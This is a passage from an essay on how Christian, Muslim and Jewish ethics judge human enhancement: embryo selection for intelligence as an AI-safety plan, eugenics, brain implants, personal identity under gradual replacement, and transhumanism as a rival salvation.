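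The Southern Baptists also regard embryos as human beings, but they did not condemn IVF altogether. They objected to the destruction of surplus embryos and to "genetic sorting, based on notions of genetic fitness and parental preferences". They asked members to use only methods that respect an embryo's right to life, especially when deciding how many embryos to create. Religion Unplugged's *SBC Clarifies New IVF And Religious Liberty Resolutions* reports that they later had to explain that this was a call for caution. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), more than 60% of evangelicals consider access to IVF a good thing.

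Zachary Sahadak of Ohio, who spoke against the resolution, had one son through IVF and another on the way. He told the meeting that he and his wife had ten more embryos, that he loved them, and that the couple would either have them or see them born into another Christian family. A couple who kept that promise would comply with much of the resolution. They would also have no reason to rank their embryos, except perhaps to decide the order of birth, because selection requires leaving some embryos out.

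However, not every technique requires embryos. The International Theological Commission's *Communion and Stewardship* (Vatican, 2004) suggested preventing inherited disease by altering the stem cells that produce a man's sperm, so that a couple could conceive in the ordinary way. Biologists who could do this for disease could probably do it for intelligence, without discarding embryos or conceiving the child in a laboratory. Drugs and brain implants for adults avoid these problems too, so anyone who opposes these methods needs an objection to enhancement itself.

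### Where therapy stops

*Communion and Stewardship* is the fullest Catholic attempt to supply one. The commission starts from the principle that parts of the body exist for the good of the whole person, so a surgeon may amputate a leg to save a life. Therapy restores physical, mental and spiritual functions. Even changing genes that a patient's descendants will inherit "would in itself be acceptable" as treatment, if researchers could do it without disproportionate risk, heavy loss of embryos, or laboratory reproduction.

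The commission rejects enhancement for other reasons. It says that people who redesign human biology claim a complete right over it, which no creature has. It also says that each person's uniqueness, which depends partly on genes, must not be treated as a means of improving some trait, and that enhancement would violate the freedom of future people, who would have no part in the decision.

The last reason applies too widely, since no child has ever had a say in its genes, and a child who inherits a cure has no more say than one who inherits an enhancement. The commission could fairly answer that anyone would agree to a cure, but most people would probably also agree to learn more easily if it had no downsides. The reason also applies much better to editing than to selection. An edited embryo might have grown up without the edit, but a selected child would otherwise never have been born, so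 it is difficult to say that the choice took away any freedom the child would have had.

The argument from uniqueness is no stronger. The Southern Baptists' older *Resolution On Genetic Technology And Cloning* also describes the genetic code as unique to each member of the species. But identical twins share almost all of their genetic code, and they are two people with equal dignity. A child with an edited genome would be at least as distinct from everyone else as a twin is.

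The remaining claim, that people have no right to go beyond therapy, depends on where therapy stops. In a pamphlet for the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, Marilyn Coors gives two easy cases. A genetic change that cures cystic fibrosis is therapy, and one that lets people see in the dark is enhancement. Her harder example is a person 4 feet 4 inches tall who could be treated to reach either 5 feet 4 or 6 feet 4.

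Vaccines are even harder to reconcile with the commission's definition, because they give a child an immunity that nobody is born with rather than restoring a lost function. The Catholic Church accepts vaccination, so the relevant distinction must be between protecting health and pursuing other aims, not between restoring functions and adding them.

Stimulants are used on both sides of this second line, between therapy and enhancement. A boy with attention deficit disorder takes methylphenidate as therapy, and his classmate takes the same tablet before an exam as enhancement. Doctors diagnose the disorder by setting a cut-off on a continuous scale of symptoms, so the two boys may have very similar symptoms.

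A single genetic change could both prevent disease and raise mental ability. In 2012 researchers in Iceland described a rare variant of the APP gene that protects against Alzheimer's disease. Elderly carriers also kept their mental abilities better than other people their age without Alzheimer's. If a doctor gave a child this variant to prevent dementia, the commission could treat the extra ability as a side effect, since it accepts that an act with a good purpose may have unintended effects. If the parents asked for the same variant to make the child smarter, it would be enhancement. The child would be the same either way, and only the parents' reason would differ. Many variants that slightly raise intelligence test scores are also associated with a lower risk of dementia, so parents could describe much enhancement as prevention.

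One Catholic article, *Germ-line genetic engineering*, instead defines therapy more narrowly. It argues that changing the genome for the sake of future generations is not therapy, and that it may be wrong even for identifiable genetic diseases. There is some logic to this, because a doctor needs a patient, and people who do not yet exist are not patients. But the same reasoning would also rule out calling it therapy when a woman takes folic acid before she conceives to protect a future baby's spine.

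Although the line between treatment and enhancement is blurred, some cases fall clearly on each side. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to produce people cleverer than Einstein, which is clearly enhancement. But the distinction does not by itself explain why enhancement would be wrong, just as the difference between repairing a house and extending it does not explain why building an extension would be wrong.

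Some evangelicals put the objection in terms of a worldview. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, the ERLC, published its *Evangelical Statement of Principles* on AI. Christianity Today (2019) reported about 65 initial signatories, including the convention's president. The signatories welcome AI in medicine but reject the "materialist and consequentialist worldview" in which AI becomes a means of "improving, changing, or completing human beings". Polygenic scores come from statistical analysis of large genetic databases, so using them to rank embryos is at least close to what the signatories had in mind. However, a couple could use such a score without being materialists or believing that their child would be incomplete without it.

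### Disability and eugenics

*Communion and Stewardship* uses Down's syndrome as an example of what therapy could do. The commission admits that gene therapy would change a person's appearance and "mental gifts", but says it would release a "real identity which is blocked by a defective gene". The biology is wrong, since people with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of a whole chromosome, usually from conception, so there was never an earlier self without it. With this example, the commission also in effect concedes that raising a person's intelligence, even by a great deal, is not wrong in itself.

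Theologians of disability distrust the idea that an impairment hides a truer person. The Dutch ethicist Hans Reinders thinks Christians went wrong much earlier, when they located the image of God in reason and will. By that standard, a woman with a profound intellectual disability is less than fully human. Reinders bases her worth on God's friendship, which she need not do anything to receive. Similarly, the draft on disability in the Southern Baptists' *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) says that physical, intellectual or developmental differences leave a person's dignity "undiminished".

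On this view, more intelligence doesn't increase anyone's worth, but it may still make their life better. Good eyesight also makes people's lives better, and few people think that correcting poor eyesight insults the blind.

In paragraph 117 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV warns that once people see human beings as something to improve, some lives will seem less worthy than others. Disabled critics of prenatal testing have long argued that when parents select against a condition, they send a hurtful message to everyone who has it. Defenders of testing point to folic acid, which prevents spina bifida without offending anyone who has it. But folic acid protects a child whom the parents will have anyway, while selection gives them a different child. A man with Down's syndrome may reasonably feel that a clinic that screens out the condition would have screened him out. Ranking ordinary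 embryos by predicted IQ does not single out any group in the same way, though it treats a score as a reason to prefer one possible child to another.

Critics often call this eugenics, and transhumanism has historical ties to the eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, when many Protestant clergy supported it.

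Supporters of embryo selection answer that the evil lay in the coercion, and that parents who choose freely for their own child's benefit are doing something different. This answers the charge that a fertility clinic is repeating those crimes well, but it answers Leo less completely, because the old eugenicists also taught people to rank one another by inherited quality, and a cheap test could revive that habit without any law. *Dignitas Personae* includes a related argument, that enhancement would favour whatever qualities one culture happens to admire.

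The answer is also weaker when enhancement is meant as a safety measure. Parents who want a healthy or clever child usually think of the child's own good, but people who want to produce geniuses to solve alignment think mainly of everyone else's, as the eugenicists did. *Communion and Stewardship* warns that if doctors may sacrifice part of a person's body for "social interests", the state could justify eugenic sterilisation in the same way. Benson-Tilsen and his colleagues do not propose to force anyone, and it makes a great difference that parents would choose freely. But a government that believed only geniuses could save the country might compel people to take part.

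### Who would rule whom?

The International Theological Commission foresees a division between a superior humanity and a "primitive, pre-technological humanity ultimately doomed for extinction", and asks who would decide which group each person belonged to. If the only problem were that the rich would buy enhancement first, governments could subsidise it, as they subsidise schools.

Subsidies would not solve the problem of inequality for the safety plan, which depends on a small number of people being far more able than everyone else. Inequality is a side effect of selling embryo tests, but it would be the purpose of this plan. The enhanced researchers would judge whether a superintelligence was safe to build, and nobody of ordinary intelligence could check their reasoning. Most people would be in roughly the same position with advanced AI, although the researchers would at least be human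 and might explain themselves patiently.

C. S. Lewis, the English literary scholar and Christian writer, made a deeper objection in *The Abolition of Man*, three lectures he published in 1943. He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, including those not yet born, with nature as the instrument. If one generation learned to make its descendants as it pleased, all later generations would be its subjects. They would be weaker than their makers, even with wonderful machines in their hands, because "we have pre-ordained how they are to use them". Lewis thought that the makers, whom he called the Conditioners, would have put themselves outside the moral tradition that all civilisations share, and would then have only their own impulses to guide them.

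Selecting for intelligence does not obviously give the makers this sort of power. Clever children argue back, and they may be better than other people at noticing when someone is manipulating them. Lewis's warning applies much more directly to choosing values. Benson-Tilsen says that nobody knows how to select for wisdom or sanity, and for now that is a protection. But the planners have a strong reason to want this ability, because a genius with bad values might build the system they fear. Millidge's criticism was that human enhancement has its own alignment problem. The more seriously the planners take that criticism, the more they will want to choose the children's values as well as their intelligence.

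Parents already try to shape how their children turn out. In its 2025 resolution *On Restoring Moral Clarity through God's Design*, the Southern Baptist Convention affirms that God gave parents the main responsibility for "raising, educating, and discipling" their children. The Hungarian teacher László Polgár decided before his daughters were born to raise them to be geniuses, settled on chess, and taught them at home. Judit, the youngest, became the strongest female player in history. If Polgár was free to do that, it is hard to see why a couple should not be free to choose an embryo with slightly better prospects at school.

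The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replies that a daughter can quarrel with her father about chess and give it up, but she cannot give up her genes, so she can never be on equal terms with the people who chose them. He is right that genes are more permanent than lessons, though nobody can undo an early childhood either. But six hours of chess a day directs a child's life far more closely than a higher IQ does, since an able child can become a chemist or a comedian. Lewis would have agreed that the kind of education matters. He compared good teachers to grown birds that teach young ones to fly, and bad teachers to poultry-keepers, who raise young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

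### Playing God and altering his creation

The most common complaint is that genetic engineers are "playing God". The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters wrote a book on the phrase in the 1990s and found very little theology in it. He thinks people use it mainly as a warning to stop. They tend to treat DNA as sacred, as if God had finished creation and forbidden any changes to it, whereas Peters believes that God is still creating and that human beings, as creatures, have a part in the work. Farmers who breed wheat and doctors who treat malaria also change what they find in nature.

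Peters does not conclude that every genetic change is wise. He worries that parents may come to see children as merchandise of varying quality, and he insists that God loves each child regardless of genetic make-up. His argument removes the objection that the genome is off limits, but it does not weaken the gift argument.

Muslim jurists discuss a similar question through Qur'an 4:119, in which Satan vows to command people to slit the ears of cattle and alter God's creation. A well-known saying of Muhammad condemns women who tattoo themselves or file their teeth for beauty, and so change what God created. But he also reportedly allowed a man who had lost his nose in battle to wear a gold one. Jurists have generally inferred that people may repair the body but not remake it for vanity, which is close to the Catholic distinction between therapy and enhancement.

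In 1998 a council of jurists at the Muslim World League in Mecca applied this to genes, allowing genetic engineering to prevent or treat disease but forbidding it to improve the human stock. The ruling does not settle the matter for all Muslims, who have no central authority comparable to the Vatican. Some early commentators thought that "God's creation" in the verse meant God's religion, in which case the verse has little to do with bodies. The objection about vanity is also open to argument. A woman who files her teeth wants to be admired, whereas parents who hope their child will understand more want something the Qur'an praises, although the 1998 ruling would still forbid them to use genetic engineering for it.

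Many Muslim jurists who believe that the soul arrives at 120 days allow a married couple to use IVF and to test embryos for serious disease, which the Vatican forbids. Their main objection to selecting for intelligence is its purpose, so they might view it differently if the aim were to save lives rather than to satisfy ambition.

### Would an emergency justify it?

Suppose that enhancement is normally wrong, but that AI will probably kill everyone without it. Some religious traditions hold that certain acts are wrong whatever they would prevent. St Paul rejects the idea of doing evil so that good may come, and Catholic teaching applies this to the deliberate killing of the innocent. By this reasoning, someone who believes that discarding an embryo is such a killing must not do it, even to save eight billion people. The Southern Baptists' proposed resolutions for 2026 include one on political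 violence that rejects "any claim that righteous ends justify unrighteous means". Bible Gateway (2026) reports that the convention did condemn political violence, and it would be hard for its members to justify applying the principle there but not to laboratory research.

However, only some of the objections describe acts that are wrong in every circumstance. The fears that enhanced people would look down on others and that parents would be disappointed are about consequences. *Communion and Stewardship* objects to germline therapy partly because the risks are "disproportionate", and a large enough benefit could make them proportionate. In an emergency, a Catholic could therefore consistently refuse embryo selection while reconsidering drugs that make adults more intelligent.

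In Benson-Tilsen's calculation, enhanced people end the danger in year 40 instead of year 50. The table below extends that calculation to the lives at stake in today's population of 8.2 billion.

| Yearly chance of fatal AGI | Gain in the chance of survival | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 5 percentage points | About 420 million |
| 10% | About 1 point | About 79 million |
| 30% | Less than one in a million | About 5,000 |

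In the first two rows, a programme that left 90,000 embryos behind would save far more people than it sacrificed, even if every embryo counted as a person. In the third, it would sacrifice many more than it saved. The case for this sacrifice therefore weakens as the danger from AI grows, because the children would almost certainly come too late. All three figures are generous, since they assume the programme is sure to work.

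A position between these two has a long history in Islamic law, where a maxim holds that necessity makes forbidden things permissible. Al-Ghazali, a jurist and theologian who died in 1111, considered an enemy army that advances behind Muslim captives. He allowed the defenders to shoot, although they would kill innocent people, but only if the need was unavoidable, certain, and shared by the whole community. He did not allow the passengers of a sinking boat to throw one person overboard to save the others, because the passengers were not the whole community.

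AI catastrophe would meet the last condition more fully than anything al-Ghazali imagined, but it does not clearly meet the others. Nobody can be certain that the danger is real or that engineered children would remove it, and governments could try to halt AI first. Benson-Tilsen would reply that a halt cannot last forever, so enhancement is eventually unavoidable. But that is a prediction about the next fifty years, whereas the defenders in al-Ghazali's example could already see the army.

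Jewish law has a comparable limit. The duty to save life overrides nearly every commandment, but it does not permit murder. Since an embryo outside the womb is not a person in Jewish law, a rabbi might well conclude that selecting embryos to prevent a catastrophe is not murder.

The International Theological Commission endorses the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that people should act in ways compatible with "the permanence of an authentically human life on earth", and cites it against transhumanists. But anyone who accepts the rule and believes the warnings of an AI catastrophe has a strong duty to prevent it. For a Catholic, that duty supports stopping AI much more than it supports engineering people for higher intelligence, because stopping AI breaks no commandment.

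### What a child born to solve alignment would be owed

In 2000 an American couple used IVF and embryo testing to have a son, Adam Nash, whose tissue matched that of his sister Molly. She had a fatal blood disorder, and doctors treated her with cells from his umbilical cord. Critics said that the parents had made one child as a means to save another, but Immanuel Kant's rule forbids treating people merely as means. Adam's contribution was over within minutes of his birth, and nothing suggests that his parents loved him only for his cells.

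A child selected to work on alignment would need twenty years of preparation before starting that career. The planners would owe such a child at least the freedom to refuse. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. A girl selected for this work would therefore have the right to study music instead, and her parents and their funders would have no claim on her.

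This freedom need not defeat the plan, but the plan would require more children. If one child in ten chose to do the research, the planners would need ten times as many children as researchers. For people who count embryos as persons, the moral harm would also be ten times as great. The planners would therefore be tempted to persuade the children, but a ten-year-old who hears that everyone may die unless she is good at mathematics is only formally free to refuse.

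She would also be owed honesty about her origins, care for any harm the genetic changes had done, and parents who would have wanted her even without the emergency. The last is very close to what the commission means by receiving a child as a gift. It would matter most if the plan failed, or if someone else solved the problem while she was still a child.

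## Would joining brains to machines protect humanity or replace it?

A child selected today would need twenty years to become a researcher, but surgeons can already implant a computer link in an adult's brain. Musk and Altman hope such links will one day let people keep up with AI. So far the devices are for patients, and most religious critics of transhumanism welcome that use.

### From healing to enhancement

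In June 2026 China approved its first commercial brain-computer interface, NEO, for certain people with paralysis. The Washington Stand's *The Next Temptation* (2026) is a conservative Protestant response to NEO and to Neuralink, whose implants let paralysed patients control computers by thought. Its author, Robert Maginnis, is a retired American army officer at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby group. He calls the implants genuine medical achievements and compares them to pacemakers, artificial hips and cochlear implants. He objects to their use by healthy people: "Restoration reflects compassion. Enhancement introduces an entirely different moral question."

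Other Christian writers draw a similar line. Dartmouth Apologia praises Blindsight, Neuralink's implant for blind people, before asking how far such technology should go. *Christianity, Technology, and Culture in the Age of the Posthuman* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of *Christian Bioethics*, reports that several contributors think Christians can accept some enhancement, but that all of them reject the philosophy behind transhumanism.

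As with stimulants, the same implant could treat a paralysed man and enhance a healthy typist. Maginnis objects to transhumanism, the philosophy he sees "riding on AI's shoulders", rather than to AI itself, which he calls a tool. But the typist might only want to write faster, which doesn't require being a transhumanist.

Maginnis also argues that human worth comes from God, not from upgrades. But if an implant cannot increase a person's worth, it presumably cannot reduce that worth either.

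### The Catholic objection to hybrids

Pope Leo XIV objects to human-machine hybrids in paragraphs 116 and 126 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In the paragraphs between, he warns that some lives will seem less worthy once people treat human beings as something to improve, and he writes that love matures through limits. These are reasons not to admire the hybrid as a higher kind of human being. A deaf girl with a cochlear implant is part machine, but neither she nor her parents need to think she is superior to other deaf children.

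The International Theological Commission also treats the hybrid mainly as an ideal, saying that posthumanists celebrate the cyborg, a combination of organism and machine. When the commission discusses actual devices, it lists electronic implants among the means of enhancement and asks how far people may go, but it doesn't rule implants out.

The document's remark that people who remodel their bodies come to "own" them is in paragraph 47, which begins with advances in medicine and robotics, including cyborgs. The paragraph welcomes the gains for health. Its examples of the problem are cosmetic surgery, hormones and drugs that improve concentration, which people use to pursue a perfect body. The remark would fit someone who replaced a working implant every two years to have the latest model, but it doesn't fit a paralysed woman who uses an implant to lift a cup with a robotic arm, because she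 is trying to take part in ordinary life again.

Implants also raise a more literal question of ownership, because part of a person's body can depend on a company's finances. Around 2020 Second Sight, a Californian company, stopped supporting its artificial retinas, leaving more than 350 blind people with devices in their eyes that it would no longer repair or improve.

### Hershenov's three arguments

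These objections all depend on why people want an implant or how they come to see themselves. David Hershenov, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, bases his objection on what happens to the body. In *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (2025), he considers people who hope to prolong their mental lives by replacing their organic body parts with inorganic ones. He gives a metaphysical, a moral and a theological reason for Christians to be wary.

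The metaphysical argument is that we are human animals, and an animal cannot become inorganic. Hershenov (2019), in *Why transhumanists can't survive the death of their bodies?*, had already argued without theology that other views struggle to explain how a person relates to the animal. Suppose Ruth is sitting in a chair. The animal in the chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ruth is something else, two thinkers are sitting there with the same thoughts, and she cannot tell which one she is. *Animalism and Brains*, by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, calls this kind of doubling needlessly complex. It is simpler to say that Ruth is the animal. If she is, she dies when surgeons have replaced enough of the animal to kill it, even if the result talks like her.

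The moral argument is for people who think that Ruth overlaps with the animal without being identical to it, perhaps as a statue overlaps with its bronze. Ruth might then survive the replacement, but the surgeons would still kill a human animal. The surgeons might appeal to the principle of double effect, which Catholic moralists apply to acts with both good and bad results. Under this principle, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, even if it could shorten the patient's life, as long as the doctor does not intend the death as an end or a means and the benefit is great enough. Similarly, the surgeons might say they intend only to rebuild Ruth and merely foresee that the animal will die.

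Hershenov replies that they cannot intend to rebuild Ruth in silicon without also intending to kill the animal, because rebuilding her requires taking apart all the living tissue that makes her up. Morphine relieves pain whether or not the patient dies, but no animal can survive losing all its living parts.

The surgeons could answer that the death contributes nothing to their plan, and that they would be glad if the animal survived. Some Catholic moralists have used the same reasoning to defend craniotomy, an operation in which a doctor crushed a baby's skull to save a mother in obstructed labour. They argue that the doctor intended to make the head smaller, not to kill the child. But in 1884 the Vatican's Holy Office ruled that Catholic schools could not safely teach that craniotomy was permissible. Catholics who agree with that ruling will probably side with Hershenov.

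The animal's status as a victim is less clear. If it has no thoughts of its own, killing it seems no worse than destroying other living tissue. If it shares Ruth's thoughts, it agreed to the operation when she did. That consent would satisfy many secular readers, but not Christians who think killing people is wrong even when they ask for it.

The theological argument concerns the intermediate state, in which many Christians believe the dead await resurrection. When the animal died, Ruth would no longer be biologically alive, even if she and the animal had been distinct. Hershenov thinks this would begin the intermediate state that God has ordained, so the surgery would bring about what she hoped to avoid. This argument will not persuade Christians such as Sloane, who doubt that anyone survives between death and resurrection.

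### At which step does the animal die?

Suppose that surgeons replace Ruth's body with artificial parts in stages, starting with a hip. The artificial hip does not kill her, but once her body is completely artificial, it contains no animal.

| Newly artificial parts | What is still organic | Is the animal alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs, eyes and ears | Nearly all the vital organs | Yes |
| The rest of the body below the head, and the skull | The brain | Yes, according to Pruss; no, if most of an animal has to be organic |
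| The cerebrum, which does most of the thinking | The brainstem and other lower parts of the brain | Yes, if a working brainstem is enough |
| The rest of the brain | Nothing | No |

By the end of the second stage, Ruth has lost about 98% of her original body by weight. Pruss argues that a human animal could survive losing everything except its brain, so he would say she is still alive. Some philosophers think the animal lives as long as its brainstem does, because the brainstem regulates breathing and other vital functions. They would have to say Ruth survives the third stage, when silicon does nearly all her thinking, and dies in the fourth, even though she might not notice anything.

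The brain could also change gradually. If surgeons replaced 1% of Ruth's neurons every month, each operation would replace 860 million, and the work would take just over eight years. She could talk to the surgeons throughout. Most people feel she would still be there at the end. In *Will I ever be a Cyborg?*, Cuhna (2023) argues from this intuition that animalists are either wrong or need a different account of what an organism is. For example, if engineers could make artificial cells that fed, repaired themselves and divided, it might be reasonable to call the result an animal.

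However, Ruth's conversation is poor evidence that she has survived, because an accurate replacement would say the same things either way. The fact that no single operation seems to kill her is also weak evidence. A poisoner can kill a man with small daily doses of arsenic, even if no single dose is fatal. Animals can die gradually, and there may be no exact month in which Ruth does.

That answer is harder to combine with Hershenov's theological argument. If Ruth's soul passes into the intermediate state, it seems there should be a definite moment when it does. Even if God knows that moment, the surgeons would not know which operation to refuse.

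If everyone went through all four stages, human beings would be extinct on Hershenov's view, even if eight billion machines remembered being human. By Bostrom's definition, this would not be an existential catastrophe if the machines were worthy successors.

### If a person is a mind

*Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2025), which follows Aquinas, argues that whether a technology could make someone immortal depends on what a person is. Transhumanists usually say that a person is a mind, and that a person survives as long as their memories, values and character continue and their earlier states help to cause the later ones.

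In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) considers a "hemisphere upgrade", in which surgeons replace half of a person's brain with powerful silicon circuits. The patient will want to know who will wake up, and it seems there must be a definite answer. But if survival is only a matter of enough continuity, there may not be one. Historians can know all the facts about the Norman Conquest and still disagree about whether England was the same nation afterwards, because they have to decide how much continuity a nation needs. We would likewise have to decide whether half a brain is enough for a person to survive.

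Weir thinks this leaves transhumanists with a dilemma. They want to survive to enjoy a better life themselves, which makes most sense if survival is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. But their argument that they would survive relies on a theory that denies this. One reply is that people should go on valuing survival when they learn what it consists of, just as someone who loves cubes should go on loving them after learning that they are six-sided solids with square faces. Weir instead compares these people to someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and who has good reason to value it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

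Weir's comparison is the better one if people think of survival as something deeper than continuity. But if survival is only continuity, then continuity is all anyone has ever had, and most people who became convinced of this would probably still want to wake up tomorrow. They would still have a reason to avoid drastic enhancement because, as Weir points out, people who value continuity should prefer changes that preserve a lot of it.

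Francescotti (2021) tries to show that Ruth can be an animal now and still survive as a machine. She may be an animal only for part of her existence, as she was once a child. In the first version of this account, a later individual is Ruth if two conditions hold:

1. It is physically continuous with her.
2. Nothing else that is physically continuous with her has more of the psychological continuity that matters for being the same person.

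Ruth meets both conditions every month. A scan of her running on a distant computer would fail the first condition if physical continuity requires some of the same matter to carry over from each stage to the next. This account also answers Hershenov's moral argument, because there is no second being for the surgeons to kill. The animal is Ruth, and she still exists after she stops being an animal.

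Hershenov would deny that anything could stop being an animal and still exist. A dog does not seem able to outgrow being a dog in the way a child outgrows childhood. It is hard to see how to settle this, since both sides rely partly on what people are inclined to say about operations that nobody has performed.

Christians have another reason to wonder whether a human body must always live as an organism does. Paul says "flesh and blood" cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and Aquinas taught that the risen will not need food. If the risen can be human without digesting anything, metabolism is not essential to a human body. In *Where, O Death, Is Your Sting?*, McBride explores what connecting a living brain to a robotic body would mean for a religion based on resurrection. Hershenov could answer that God would transform Ruth's own flesh, whereas the surgeons would discard it.

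### Theologians who accept the cyborg

In the 1980s the American scholar Donna Haraway made the cyborg a symbol of freedom from fixed categories. Her cyborg can combine human, animal and technological parts, and *Aging*, an essay on medical technology, calls it "simply a mixture". In *Cyborg Selves* (2012), the theologian Jeanine Thweatt draws on Haraway and distinguishes the cyborg from the uploaded mind. She finds the cyborg easier to reconcile with Christianity because it still has a body and depends on others. Hershenov's argument does not count against such a cyborg as long as the animal in it stays alive.

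Some theologians add that Christians already worship someone who is both divine and human, so they should not assume that mixtures are impure. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Council of Chalcedon taught in 451 that Christ's two natures are united "without confusion", meaning they do not blend into a third thing.

A better argument is that people have always joined themselves to tools. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, as other people would search their memories. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of his mind. If they are right, a chip that did the same job inside his skull would not make him any more of a hybrid.

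The International Theological Commission accepts part of this. It says that people and their tools shape each other. Motorways, for example, change where people live and work. It thinks that tools for thinking and communicating change people more deeply, so it doesn't treat them as neutral instruments. This seems right, and it means that the long history of tools doesn't show that every new one is harmless, though it does show that an implant isn't wrong merely because it joins a person to a machine.

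### Who would be in control?

Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and believes what it says without checking. They suggest more tentatively that he must also have accepted the information himself in the past. These conditions are a problem for anyone who hopes to stay in control of AI by merging with it. An AI that Ruth believed without checking might count as part of her mind, but she would not be supervising it. It would also supply conclusions she had never considered.

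Kurzweil's forecasts make the problem worse. The Washington Stand reports that he wants human capability to expand a millionfold by 2045, and Weir quotes his prediction that the biological part of our intelligence will become "of increasingly little consequence". If thought could be measured this way, Ruth's brain would contribute about half a minute of each year's thinking after a millionfold expansion.

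Someone who does a small share of the thinking can still have a lot of control. A judge may do much less work on a case than the lawyers and still decide it. But a judge can understand the lawyers' arguments and reject them, and Ruth would need to be able to do the same.

Some speech implants already use a language model to turn noisy brain signals into likely sentences, so software helps choose the words. The patient can remain in control because she knows what she meant to say and can reject a wrong sentence. But if an AI gave Ruth a plan she could never have thought of, she would have no intention of her own to compare it with.

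People who think that persons are minds might say that the AI would be part of Ruth, so its decisions would be her decisions. Even if that is true, it would not protect anyone else. Other people would need to know how Ruth and the AI would behave together, and they could not predict that from what they knew of Ruth, because most of the reasoning would come from a part that did not exist when they got to know her.

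Replacing Ruth's brain gradually would let surgeons check that each new part did what the old tissue had done, but this would be weak evidence that a more intelligent part was safe. A perfect copy of the tissue would preserve her values without making her more intelligent, although she might think faster once her whole brain was artificial. A part that reasoned better than her neurons would sometimes reach different conclusions from theirs, so somebody would have to test it much as developers test any other AI.

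## Does transhumanism promise a rival form of salvation?

Many religious critics would object to transhumanism even if engineers built every device transhumanists hope for and each one worked safely. They would say that people had looked for the wrong thing, or in the wrong place. These critics often call transhumanism a rival form of salvation or a religion without God, which could mean either of two things.

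The historical version of this claim is that transhumanists inherited their hopes from Christianity. David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that since the Middle Ages, Europeans have hoped to use practical inventions to recover the perfection that Adam lost. In "Apocalyptic AI" (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies of a new world whose inhabitants have purified bodies.

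As a theological claim, the idea that transhumanism promises a rival salvation means that transhumanists either want what Christians want but cannot get it through technology, or want the wrong thing. This could be true even if no transhumanist had ever heard of Christianity. Noble's historical claim does not depend on the theology, since he could be right even if there is no God.

### Grace and technique

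The International Theological Commission writes that the human family needs "a saving relationship", not "an evolutionary leap beyond the present condition". In paragraphs 126 to 128 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV likewise teaches that people find fulfilment through grace and relationships rather than by improving themselves.

Christians who say that salvation comes by grace think people need something like forgiveness from God, which technology could not supply. Suppose a man cheated his brother out of an inheritance, and the two have not spoken for ten years. He could take a drug to ease his guilt or use an AI to write a perfect apology, but only his brother can forgive him. If he secretly altered his brother's brain to make him friendly, that would not be forgiveness either.

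This is a good argument for a limited conclusion. If salvation is friendship with God, nobody can manufacture it, just as nobody can manufacture forgiveness. But that is no reason to refuse treatment for arthritis.

It is less clear whether the commission thinks transhumanists have the right goal. It says that their dreams reflect a desire that Christ fulfils, and that Christianity offers the appropriate way to go beyond human limits. But it also calls deification by God "the exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification". If critics object only to the means, they should be satisfied if God gave everyone by miracle what transhumanists hope to achieve by engineering, a thousand healthy years and the mind of a genius.

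In Patheos' *H+ 2* (2022), Ted Peters quotes the philosopher Benedikt Göcke, who says that the length of a life is "eschatologically irrelevant", meaning it makes no difference to a person's final destiny. A short life can be morally exemplary and a very long one horrendous. Göcke is therefore objecting to the goal of extending life. But if length is irrelevant to salvation, dying at 80 instead of 150 brings nobody closer to God.

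Göcke also points out that the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so no technology could make anyone live for ever. Aisha Musa, a scholar of Islam whom Patheos also cites, uses the same fact to defend life extension. The Qur'an teaches that every soul will taste death. Musa reasons that even people who never aged would die when the universe ended, so a Muslim could accept life extension without contradicting the verse.

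### Peters on two kinds of future

Peters distinguishes two kinds of future by their Latin names. *Futurum*, usually called progress, is the future that people make out of what the past has given them. *Adventus*, or arrival, is the future that only God can create, and it does not grow out of what already exists. Peters thinks that transhumanists are concerned only with *futurum*, while Christians hope mainly for *adventus*. He regards the resurrection of Jesus as the first instance of *adventus*.

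The difference matters most for people who are already dead. A girl who died of plague in 1349 gains nothing from a cure for ageing, whereas Christians expect God to raise her. Progress can only help people who are alive when it comes, or whose bodies have been preserved.

Peters does not use the distinction to condemn technology. He would offer transhumanists "a heartfelt thank you" if they helped people flourish, as long as nobody mistook this for what God has promised. The distinction also could not help a hospital decide which treatments to offer. Peters believes that God also opens the future at every moment, and so makes human creativity possible, which means that a new treatment for blindness could owe something to both kinds of future. The distinction explains what Christians hope for beyond progress, but an atheist will reply that *futurum* is the only future there is, and the distinction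 gives an atheist no reason to share that hope.

### The Orthodox account of deification

Christianity sounds most like transhumanism when Eastern Orthodox theologians describe salvation. Metanexus' *Technology and Eschatology* attributes this saying to Irenaeus, a second-century bishop: "God made Himself man, that man might become God." Irenaeus understood salvation as a process that turns human beings into gods but begins and ends in God.

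In *Godmanhood vs Mangodhood*, Gallaher (2019), an Orthodox theologian, explains how a creature could become divine without ceasing to be a creature. Orthodox writers distinguish God's essence, which nobody can reach or know, from his energies, his activity in the world. People become divine by sharing in the energies. An old analogy compares this to iron in a fire, which glows and burns like the fire but is still iron. Some early theologians also distinguished the image of God from his likeness. Everyone has the image from the start, being free, rational and able to know God, and grows into the likeness through communion with Christ.

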